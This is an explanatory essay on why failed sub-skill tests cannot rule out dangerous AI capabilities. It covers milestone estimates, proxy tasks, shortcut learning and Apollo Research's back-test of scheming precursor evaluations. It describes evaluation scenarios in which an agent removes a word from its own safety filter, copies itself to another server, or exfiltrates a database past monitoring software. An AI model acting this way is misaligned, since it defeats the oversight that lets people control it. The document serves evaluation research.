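# How AI models solve hard tasks without the sub-skills evaluators expected, and what that means for ruling out dangerous capabilities

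## How a failed test becomes a claim that a model cannot do something

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a pathogen. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, and developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, whether to keep training it and what safeguards to put around it. Evaluators can seldom directly test the dangerous capability they want to detect or rule out, called the *target capability*, so they test easier abilities that it seems to require. When a model fails those tests, they infer that it lacks the target capability too. This inference can be wrong, because models sometimes reach a hard result without the easier ability that a person would need for it.

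Many impressive skills are not dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno calls a skill dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. Musheno compares the path to a ladder. A state, a criminal group and a lone novice each start with some rungs in place, such as money, expertise or a laboratory, and the model adds others. A model that explains uranium enrichment gives little help to someone without centrifuges but more to a government that has them. Evaluators therefore need to specify who would be using the model before they can conclude much from a test score.

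### From a threat model to a test

A *threat model* describes who would cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through one for cyberattacks, in which a technical person with no security training finds and exploits software vulnerabilities to attack critical national infrastructure. The question is then whether the AI model would raise this person to the next skill tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

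Evaluators cannot test whether a model could attack a power grid by letting it attack a real one. Goemans and colleagues split the attack into finding a vulnerability and exploiting it, and they propose testing each part with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. Finding vulnerabilities is a *sub-skill* here, an easier ability that the evaluators assume the target capability depends on. A *precursor task* tests a sub-skill to give early warning of the target capability. Researchers also use a wider term, *proxy task*, for any feasible substitute for the dangerous task.

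*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) accepts stand-ins on ethical grounds but warns that performance on them does not always predict what happens in real decisions. An *end-to-end test* instead covers the whole task and scores only the final result, though some evaluators also score *milestones*, the intermediate steps. End-to-end tests are rare in the areas with the highest stakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chemical and biological evaluations generally assess individual tools rather than whole workflows, so it is unclear whether these evaluations understate or overstate the risk.

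Many current evaluations test an *agent*, a language model that runs in a loop in which it can use tools and see the results. The software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits is called the *harness* (some writers say "scaffold"). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that two models may score differently because one is more capable or because one suits the harness better.

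A failed test is a result about a model in a particular setup. For testing purposes, a model with a Python interpreter is a different subject from the same model without one. *Elicitation* is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance before judging its limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

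### The inability argument

An *inability claim* says that a model cannot do the target task even if nothing stops it from trying. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare it to keeping a diamond safe from a robber. The diamond could be safe because the robber is in jail, because the robber does not steal, or because the head of a trustworthy security firm vouches for its safety. In an inability claim, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant. This is the simplest of these arguments because it doesn't depend on locks or guards, but it is also the first to fail as models become more capable.

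Clymer and colleagues give the argument a standard form with six parts:

1. A red team (a group that plays the attacker) has identified strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if the system were unrestricted.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, after further training on the tasks themselves, for example on human demonstrations.
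4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the proxy tasks.
5. The system will go on failing them during deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and the AI system.

Everything in the list depends on the claim that a model that fails the proxy task will also fail at the strategy. This requires that any model able to do the target task can also pass the proxy task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states the same condition, that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, and notes that an unanticipated alternative path would break the argument. Such a path is a *bypass*, a route to the target result that does not use the sub-skill the evaluators had in mind.

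An example from Clymer and colleagues shows how easily a proxy task can miss other routes to the same outcome. The feared outcome is an AI system that acquires destructive power on its own, and the strategy is to survive and copy itself on the internet at a profit. The sample proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A model that cannot get through the sign-up page might still earn money by selling code or by using an account that a person opened for it. Clymer and colleagues offer the task only as an illustration, so it would be unfair to read too much into it, but it typically tests only one way to carry out the strategy.

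A proxy task can correlate with a dangerous capability even if failing the task does not rule that capability out. Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the high-level capability, but they call a selection of them adequate only if failure implies that the threat model is of no concern. The second condition is much stronger. In an invented example, evaluators give a model a 20% chance of having the target capability, and models without it always fail the proxy. If every capable model must pass the proxy, a failure lowers the probability to zero. If one capable model in four would reach the target by another route and fail the proxy, a failure lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%, which is a useful drop but does not rule the capability out. Repeating the proxy would leave the figure at 6%, because the capable models that fail it would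 fail every time.

The fine-tuning steps do not help much here either, because they guard against a model that has the sub-skill but did not show it. Clymer and colleagues concede that fine-tuning on demonstrations can miss a model that would do the proxy task with strategies unlike those demonstrated, and Goemans and colleagues concede the same in a footnote. The argument relies on the red team to imagine ways a model could do the dangerous task without doing the proxy task at all. Clymer and colleagues expect that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", and they ask only that the team be competitive with the likely attackers.

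Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and are sceptical of safety cases that rest on evaluations. They think the assumption that a dangerous task requires a particular sub-skill can perhaps be justified for misuse by people, provided that the evaluators understand the ways to attack as well as the attackers do. They see no way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, because the system may find methods that no human would use. They add that testing for a sub-skill gives early warning only if the sub-skill appears before the dangerous capability, with enough of a gap for someone to notice. Basic programming very probably comes before writing well-hidden malicious code. For most other pairs, nobody has a way to establish which comes first, and the two abilities might appear together.

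The premise also determines which tests evaluators run. Under Meta's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), evaluators first check whether all the "enabling capabilities" are present, then test the full threat scenario if they are. If a model lacks one of these capabilities but can work around it, evaluators may never run the test that would reveal the workaround.

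### Why a success and a failure are unequal evidence

A developer can show that a model has a capability by demonstrating it once, but showing that a model lacks one is harder. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success sets a lower bound on what the system can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because the system might succeed with more training, a better harness or a new way of prompting.

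In an older example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security tasks, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then put the same model into a new harness, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The 5% was therefore not the limit of what the model could do. Anthropic similarly warns from experience that when a frontier model scores zero over many trials, the task is most often broken.

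It would be a mistake to conclude that failures carry no information. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much they carry. (Kaur works at the research lab of a security company.) The setting is a set of prompts that might draw harmful output from a model. Let *p* be the rate of harmful outputs if the model is risky and *s* the lower rate if it is acceptable. After *n* prompts with no harmful output at all, the odds that the model is the risky one shrink by the factor

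((1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*))ⁿ.

With 520 prompts, a risky rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by about 0.07. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by 0.77, which is close to no evidence. A clean result therefore provides very little evidence against a danger that would rarely show up in the test. Kaur addresses the separate question of whether any elicitation could make a model produce a given output, and finds that a reproduced success is strong evidence that it could, while a null result from rare-event testing is almost no evidence that it couldn't.

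The formula assumes that the trials are roughly independent, but failures on a precursor task are often correlated. If the harness lacks a tool that the model would need, all 520 trials fail for the same reason and are no more informative than one. Deriving an upper bound therefore also requires assuming that the elicitation was good, that the setup matched what an attacker would have, and that no bypass exists.

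A completed task shows that this model, in this harness, produced this result. Treating it as a lower bound on capability still requires care, because the success may not show the ability that the test was supposed to measure. Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task conclusively establishes the capability, but they also say that a 60% score on a standard set of security questions predicts performance on similar questions much better than it predicts performance in real attacks.

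### False rule-outs and false credit

A man who never learned long division but owns a calculator applies for a job keeping accounts. The employer reasons that accounts need division and asks him to work out 8,372 ÷ 23 with pencil and paper. He fails, and the employer turns him down. With the calculator, he would have found the answer, 364, in a few seconds and could have kept the accounts. This is a *false rule-out*, in which an evaluator concludes that a candidate cannot do the target task because he lacks a sub-skill, when he can do the task without it.

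Now a school sends the same man a long-division test to do at home and marks only the answers. He uses his calculator and scores full marks, so the school certifies that he can do long division. This is *false credit*, which means passing a test without the ability it is meant to measure. He would fail the same test in an exam hall with only a pencil. The employer made the opposite mistake by testing him without his calculator and drawing a conclusion about a job in which he would have it.

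Psychologists have long separated *performance*, what someone does on a test, from *competence*, the underlying ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models and note that either can occur without the other, as when a student passes by cheating or panics and fails despite knowing the material. They complain that people who study language models mostly use the distinction to discount successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading human traits into a model too easily, and also against dismissing a capacity because the model does not achieve it in a recognizably human way.

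The panicking student and the man with the calculator both fail, but evaluators have to treat the two failures differently. The student has the sub-skill and would show it in a calmer room, as a model with a hidden sub-skill would under better elicitation. The man lacks the sub-skill, so encouragement would not help him show it. A *margin of safety* is also less reassuring in his case. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing that a model fails much easier versions of a task too, as evidence that small improvements would not make it dangerous. But someone who cannot divide 12 by 4 on paper can solve 8,372 ÷ 23 as easily as someone who nearly mastered the method, as long as both have calculators.

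A success can be scored as a failure even when the model has all the sub-skills the evaluators expected. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking problem from a test of customer-service agents, Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer than the one the test's designers had planned for. The evaluation as written counted this as a failure.

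An evaluator who sees a model fail a precursor task, or pass one suspiciously well, can check for these routes in order. The first check is whether the target task requires the sub-skill at all. The second is whether the model passed a test without the ability it was meant to measure. It may have used a *shortcut*, a pattern in the test data that gives right answers, or there may have been *contamination*, where the solution reached the model in its training data or during the test. The third is whether tools could replace the skill, starting with code execution in place of arithmetic and symbolic reasoning, then chemistry software and laboratory equipment. An *ablation*, rerunning the test without one component, shows how much that component contributed. The fourth is whether many attempts could replace skill, which is possible if the agent has a *verifier*, any means of checking whether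 a proposed solution works. *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, measures how much the extra attempts help. The last is whether someone else has already packaged the skill, as the makers of exploit kits did for less skilled criminals. The evaluator then has to decide whether success by an unplanned route counts as the capability, and what a claim of inability must include to allow for such routes.

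## Checking whether the harder task really requires the sub-skill

Evaluators usually leave unstated the assumption that every way of doing a dangerous task uses the easier skill, though it shapes which tests they choose to run. One method of estimating rare successes includes this assumption in its calculation, so anyone can work out how far off the estimate will be if the assumption is false.

### Multiplying the success rates of the steps

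The simplest way to measure how often an agent completes a task is to run the whole task many times and count the successes. This is slow when success is rare. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per run needs 1,000 runs on average to succeed once, and a single run of a long task can take hours.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper way in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their *milestone method* divides the task into ordered steps. Evaluators start the agent at each step in turn, in a prepared state where all the earlier steps are already complete, and count how often it gets through that one step. They then multiply the success rates:

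P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | M₁, …, Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that the agent passes the second milestone once it has passed the first. Phuong and colleagues combine the rates with a Bayesian formula, built on this multiplication, that also gives an upper bound. Testing the steps separately can save a lot of computing. Suppose an agent passes each of two steps 5% of the time. In 100 runs of the whole task, only about five reach the second step, so the evaluators learn very little about it. If they test each step 100 times instead, the variance of their estimate of the overall success rate falls by a factor of about 9.5 for roughly the same amount of computing.

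The product is a sound estimate of the chance that the agent completes the task by passing every milestone in order. It equals the chance of completing the task at all only under a condition that Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, spell out: the agent can solve the task only by completing all the milestones in the specified order. Without that condition, the probability has two parts:

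P(task) = P(task, through every milestone) + P(task, by any other route)

The milestone method estimates the first part and treats the second as zero.

Take an invented case in which an agent has to steal a database. The evaluators list three steps: get into the network (the agent manages this 50% of the time), take over an administrator's account (20%) and copy the database past the monitoring software (1%). The product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%. But there is also a backup of the database on a forgotten server with a weak password, which nobody put on the list, and the agent has a 5% chance of finding and opening it. If it tries both routes, and success on one is independent of success on the other, its chance of getting the database is

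1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.051,

or about 5.1%. That is some fifty times the evaluators' estimate, and almost all of it comes from the route they didn't measure. Testing the three listed steps more carefully would only give them a more precise 0.1%.

The agent might instead try only one route per run. If it goes for the backup in only one run in ten, the total is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6%, still six times the estimate. An attacker who knows about the backup would tell the agent to go there every time.

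Phuong and colleagues ran two Gemini 1.0 models on a task called "Implement paper", ten times from the start of each of four milestones. Both models failed every run, and the reported upper bound on the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. Reaching the same bound from whole-task runs alone would take about 10,000 failures in a row. Forty runs are enough only because evaluators multiply the milestone probabilities together, which is valid only if there is no other route to completing the task. To test for other routes, evaluators have to start runs at the beginning and let the agent finish however it can. Ten failures in such runs rule out, at 97.5% confidence, only success rates above about 31%.

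In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the "Implement paper" record on the assumption that the agent skips no milestone and has no alternative route. They point out that the tests do not check this assumption, and that there may be ways to reach the goal other than through the four milestones. They calculate that, even if the assumption holds, the forty failures support a risk below 1% for at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

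Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also describe how multiplying the steps' success rates can give the wrong answer even when the list of steps is complete. Suppose one user in twenty knows a trick that gets the agent through both steps of a two-step task, and the agent never succeeds without it. If each step is tested separately with new users, each has a success rate of 5%, and the product is 0.25%. The true rate for the whole task is 5%, because the users who get the agent through the first step also get it through the second.

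### A test on ten agent tasks

Højmark and Pimpale tested the milestone method on tasks that models completed often enough for the researchers to measure the true success rate directly. They built ten tasks, each with two to eight milestones, in which an agent worked in a terminal, ran Python code and solved logic and mathematics questions. Most runs used GPT-4o, and the easier tasks used GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times.

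They then graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone, in the right order, as well as the correct final answer. This guarantees that the method's assumption holds, and on nine of the ten tasks the true success rate fell inside the 97.5% interval around the milestone estimate. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it.

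One of the tasks was a five-milestone scavenger hunt through a set of folders, where each text file held a puzzle leading to the next. The milestone method estimated GPT-4o's success rate at 39.2%, with an upper limit of 47.7%. With strict grading, the agent succeeded in 46% of full runs, within the limit. When only the final answer counted, it succeeded in 79%. An evaluator who took the upper limit as a worst case would have underestimated that success rate by more than 30 percentage points.

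Reporting errors may explain part of the 33-point gap between the strict score (46%) and the lenient score (79%). The agent had to report its intermediate results through a submission tool, so a run that completed every step but misreported one would fail the strict grading and pass the lenient one. Only reading the transcripts would separate these runs from real bypasses. On a trivial task, in which the agent submitted 1, then repeatedly doubled the number and submitted the result, it scored 96% under both gradings.

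The test also favored the method because Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each step depended on the result of the one before. They expect the method to underestimate success rates by more in realistic work, where the order of steps is looser. The tasks were fairly easy too, with true success rates mostly between 25% and 96%. Evaluators would most like to use the method when a model succeeds once in 10,000 runs, but nobody can check it in the same way at that rate.

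The prepared starting states caused a separate error on the one task where the estimate missed under strict grading. Only seven of 100 attempts had passed the task's first milestone, and those seven solutions were poor, so the agent began the second milestone from a bad position and the estimate came out too low. When the researchers substituted a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, compared with a true rate of 1%.

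### Which steps are unavoidable

Some tasks do seem to have only one path. One example is the Bitcoin wallet task in Phuong and colleagues' set. The MATS researchers, who are otherwise critical of the milestone method, found it hard to think of any way to do this task without completing its milestones in the listed order. For tasks like this, they expect the milestone method to be more precise than running the whole task.

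Most of the examples they considered, however, can be solved in many ways. A programmer who has to fix several bugs in a large codebase can often begin with any of them, and a person solving a crossword can fill in the words in many orders. In a task to build a website for playing hexagonal chess, the agent can choose among many web frameworks and many ways to write the rules of the game, so starting it from a prepared state halfway through commits it to choices it might never have made. Phuong and colleagues met the same difficulty with a task about a computer worm and reported that its milestones were hard to define.

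Evaluators usually judge a step unavoidable because they have tried to think of a way around it and failed. That is decent evidence for a short task with a precise goal. It is weaker for longer tasks, which have more points where an agent could take a different route, and weaker still if the agent knows tools or methods that the evaluators don't. Successful runs provide better evidence. If an agent sometimes completes the task, or an easier version of it, evaluators can check whether it ever succeeded without completing the step. A single such run shows that the step is not necessary.

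A step can also be necessary for the test but not for the harm, as with the sign-up page on Mechanical Turk. An agent needs a wallet to complete the wallet task, but an agent that spreads on its own could get money elsewhere. Evaluators have to check both whether the task requires each step and whether the threat model requires the task.

### How far a failure should lower the estimate

In the earlier example, where a failed proxy lowered the probability from 20% to about 6%, models without the target capability always failed. In practice some of them pass, and Bayes' rule takes both failure rates into account:

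P(capable | fails) = P(fails | capable) × P(capable) / P(fails)

Suppose evaluators give a model a 30% chance of having the target capability before testing. They believe that 40% of capable models would fail the sub-skill test, because those models reach the target by another route, and that 90% of incapable models would fail it. The overall chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75. If the model fails, the probability that it is capable drops from 30% to 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%, or roughly half. A pass would have raised it to 72%.

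How much a failed test lowers the probability that a model has the dangerous capability depends on the ratio of two failure rates, here 40% for capable models and 90% for incapable ones. Evaluators can usually estimate the 90% fairly well by running the test on weak models. The 40% is harder to measure because it requires models known to have the capability, and for a new danger there may be none. To lower the probability from 30% to 1%, evaluators would have to know that only about 2% of capable models fail the test.

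Testing a second sub-skill may or may not help. If capable models fail the two tests independently and both tests have the same failure rates, failing both lowers the 30% to about 8%. But if a single tool lets a capable model do without both sub-skills, that model will fail both tests together. If incapable models also fail both together, the second failure adds no evidence and the figure stays at 16%.

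### Models that solve a harder problem and fail an easier one

Researchers have measured, in harmless subjects, how often a model that solves a hard problem fails an easier one that it seems to contain. The first systematic study was *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They took 732 easy questions in mathematics, coding and instruction-following, had GPT-4 write harder versions, and had people select and correct the results. Each hard question had to require every step of the easy one and at least one more. In one pair, the easy question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows, and the model must find the number of windows.

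Their *consistency score* is the chance that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it answered the hard one correctly. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, and scored 88.1% in coding. Stronger models were usually more consistent. Yang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's inconsistencies to misread questions and distracting details, among other things.

When GPT-4 Turbo solved a hard coding problem, it had an 88.1% chance of solving the easy version, but its success rate on the easy coding problems overall was 85.5%. Knowing that it had solved the harder problem therefore raised the chance that it would solve the easier one by less than three points. For an inability claim, the most important figure is how often the model can solve the hard problem when it fails the easy one, which can be calculated from the published rates. GPT-4 Turbo solved 80.8% of the hard coding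 problems, and it would fail the easy version for 11.9% of those, or 9.6% of all cases. It failed the easy version in 14.5% of all cases, so when it failed an easy coding problem, it still had about a two-in-three chance of solving the harder problem built on it. An evaluator who took failure on the easy problem as proof that the model couldn't solve the harder one would usually have been wrong. GPT-4's part in writing the hard problems does not seem to explain this, because the same calculation gives about 61% for Claude 3 Opus. For GPT-4 Turbo in instruction-following, it gives about 39%.

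Newer models make fewer mistakes of every kind, but they still show the same pattern. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly so that the answer became obvious. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some work. In the edited version there are 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the originals and 62.9% of the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%.

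Malek and colleagues then reworded 64 of the easy puzzles, turning the chameleons into football fans who change their allegiance, without changing the logic. Every model did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 55% to 66% on this subset and o3 from 75% to 80%. The models had often reproduced reasoning from the famous original, so at least some of the failures came from the wording rather than a missing skill. Rewording the item is a simple way to tell these two causes apart.

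The most recent comparison, *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026), includes people as well as models. It used 4,118 school mathematics questions and the records of 18,066 students who had worked on them. Cui, Do and Sachan linked each question to concepts in New York State's mathematics standards, which specify which concepts a pupil should learn first, and used these links to work out which questions were prerequisites for others. For each question that a student or model had answered correctly, they counted how many of its prerequisites the same student or model had also answered correctly.

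When students answered a question correctly, they had also got all its prerequisites right 72.7% of the time. For the best of eight models, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the figure was 48.16%, although the model answered more questions correctly than the students did. This standard is strict, because a question had about 16 prerequisites on average and one error is enough to fail. Students had also attempted only some of the questions, so they probably had fewer prerequisites to get wrong.

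On average, students answered 79.6% of all questions correctly, and 93.6% of the prerequisites of questions they had solved. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two figures were 84.0% and 84.9%. A teacher can therefore infer much about whether a student can solve easier problems from seeing them solve a hard one, but the same inference about Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have added almost nothing to what its overall score already showed.

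Cui and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models match patterns, while students build on earlier knowledge. Their study covers only mathematics, and they used a model to label the concepts, which was correct on 79.3% of a hand-checked sample. On the questions that passed the hand check, students still got every prerequisite right more often, for 81.6% of their correct answers compared with 55.7% for the best model.

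Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 15% of the prerequisites wrong for the questions it solved. If that figure replaces the 40% in the Bayesian example, a failed sub-skill test lowers the probability from 30% to about 7%. The substitution is rough, because the 15% is a share of one model's answers and the 40% was a share of capable models. A precursor task with many questions would also average out some of the slips. Still, 15% is far above the 2% the evaluators in the example would need to report a probability of 1%.

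### A back-test of precursor tasks

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has studied a case closer to dangerous capabilities than mathematics questions are. In May 2024 it built precursor tasks for *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (Apollo Research, 2025) compares the two sets retrospectively, using 22 models that were each run 100 times on every evaluation.

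The precursor tasks covered two sub-skills, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what another person knows. In an example of the first, taken from Phuong and colleagues, the agent has to write an email that contains a certain word, notice that a safety filter is blocking the word, and remove the word from the filter's list. In one task for the second, the agent orders supplies for a party where the parents will learn their baby's sex, and it must keep the doctor's result from the user. Each task had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints the agent got.

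For an early warning to work, there should be a score on the precursor tasks below which no model does well at scheming. Apollo Research tested every pairing of ten precursor thresholds with ten scheming thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but these were often close to trivial because they set the scheming threshold as high as 0.85. At many of the more useful settings, some models scored below the precursor threshold but above the scheming threshold. Apollo judged the method clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions and recommends testing the target capability directly where possible.

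The easy versions of the precursor tasks had some predictive value, but the hard versions had none or were misleading. This is a problem because a developer might well treat failure on the hard version, without hints, as the natural sign that a model is safe.

Apollo Research calls this work a research note, less rigorous than a paper and based on a small set of evaluations. It also says that its scheming tests mix capability with *propensity*, or what a model tends to do. A model might score low on scheming because it was unwilling, even if it was able. This fits the correlations with general capability, which were 0.816 for the precursor tasks and 0.412 (not statistically significant) for the scheming tests.

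The mixing weakens some of the results more than others. It could explain why a model passes the precursor tasks and then doesn't scheme, which would look like a false alarm. It explains the misses less easily, because a model that failed the precursor tasks but schemed in the test was evidently able to scheme, at least with the hints it had.

However, the models may have had the two sub-skills and failed the tests of them anyway, as they did with the reworded puzzles, so the misses do not prove that scheming is possible without those sub-skills. Apollo Research's own diagnosis of the hard versions supports this possibility. Many of them depended on one unexpected insight, and even very capable models scored zero if they didn't think of it. In the filter task, the agent has to suspect that something is changing its words after it writes them. A model could understand its own situation well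 and never think to check for that. It also wouldn't need to check for that in one of the later scheming tests, which measured whether it would copy itself to another server.

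## Checking whether a test can be passed by a pattern in its data

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure if something else in the test gives away the answers. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner seems to have believed that he could count. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answers and with questioners Hans could not see. Hans was usually right when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and usually wrong otherwise. He was responding to small, involuntary movements that people made when his taps reached the right number. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that machine-learning researchers now use his name for models that rely on unintended cues.

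### Why training finds shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails on data that differ systematically from them. Ordinary test data are drawn at random from the same collection as the training data, as in many benchmarks.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would sort them correctly: the shape of the object, its location, or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. A person would go by shape, but the network went by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around.

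Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training pictures. Once the location rule sorts them all correctly, no errors remain to push the network toward using shape, and nothing in the pictures indicates which rule the researchers wanted. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes how networks tend to learn the easier features when these are enough for correct classification. Which features are easy depends partly on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have used this location rule.

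Collecting more data does not help if the new data contain the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

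### The source tag and the word-overlap rule

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut in a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. It compares an older type of image classifier with a deep neural network, both of which scored very well on the usual test. The researchers then computed heatmaps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the classifier's decision. For some horse pictures, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a line of text named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag.

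Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but left the neural network's decision almost unchanged. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The tag cannot explain all of the older classifier's score, since most of the horse pictures had no tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found that this classifier also used horses with riders, as well as wooden hurdles and other riding equipment.

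Researchers found a similar problem in *natural language inference*, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first. This rule gives the right answer when "The judge was paid by the actor" is followed by "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, the large training set that most of these models used, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it.

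McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs covering this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rules give the right answer for half the pairs. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it scored at least 95% where the rules were right. Where they were wrong, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules, while guessing would have given 50%. BERT averaged about 55% on HANS overall, which on its own would look like guessing and hide how consistently BERT followed the rules.

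However, the word-overlap rule in its strict form applies to only about 0.6% of MNLI's training examples, so it cannot account for most of the 84%. HANS shows only what BERT did when the rule applied, so BERT may still have understood something about the other sentences.

BERT's poor initial results on HANS don't show that it was incapable of using word order. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples of the kinds found in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of the test. When they left some kinds of sentence out of the added examples, the results were mixed. In one case, BERT seems to have replaced one bad rule with another. It scored 0% on omitted passive sentences where the answer is yes, probably because the training still included many passives where the answer is no.

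BERT's scores are weak evidence about current models, which are much larger and do not learn the task from MNLI alone. HANS has also been public since 2019, so current models may have seen its examples in training. Newly edited items are a better test. The newer models that failed some of Malek and colleagues' edited puzzles did much better than BERT, but they failed for a similar reason. Familiar wording often led them to a solution that no longer fitted the puzzle.

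### Right answers by an unexpected method

Some models solve tasks correctly with a method that a person would not expect. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it answered short prompts such as 36 + 59. A child learns to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. The model instead ran two computations in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

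When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying, and it repeated one of them. Asking a model how it solved a problem is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has a particular sub-skill.

The two-part method also produces different errors from carrying. If the estimate is more than five away from the true sum, the answer will be off by ten but have the right last digit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose another method for three mid-sized language models. They found that these models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they suggest that the models add by a kind of rotation, much as moving a clock's hour hand five hours on from 8 gives 1. An evaluator who found no carrying in any of these models would have no reason to conclude that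 they cannot add. An agent that can run code could add without using any of these methods.

Researchers disagree about what a similar finding in physics shows. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then tested whether the model had recovered Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

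F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

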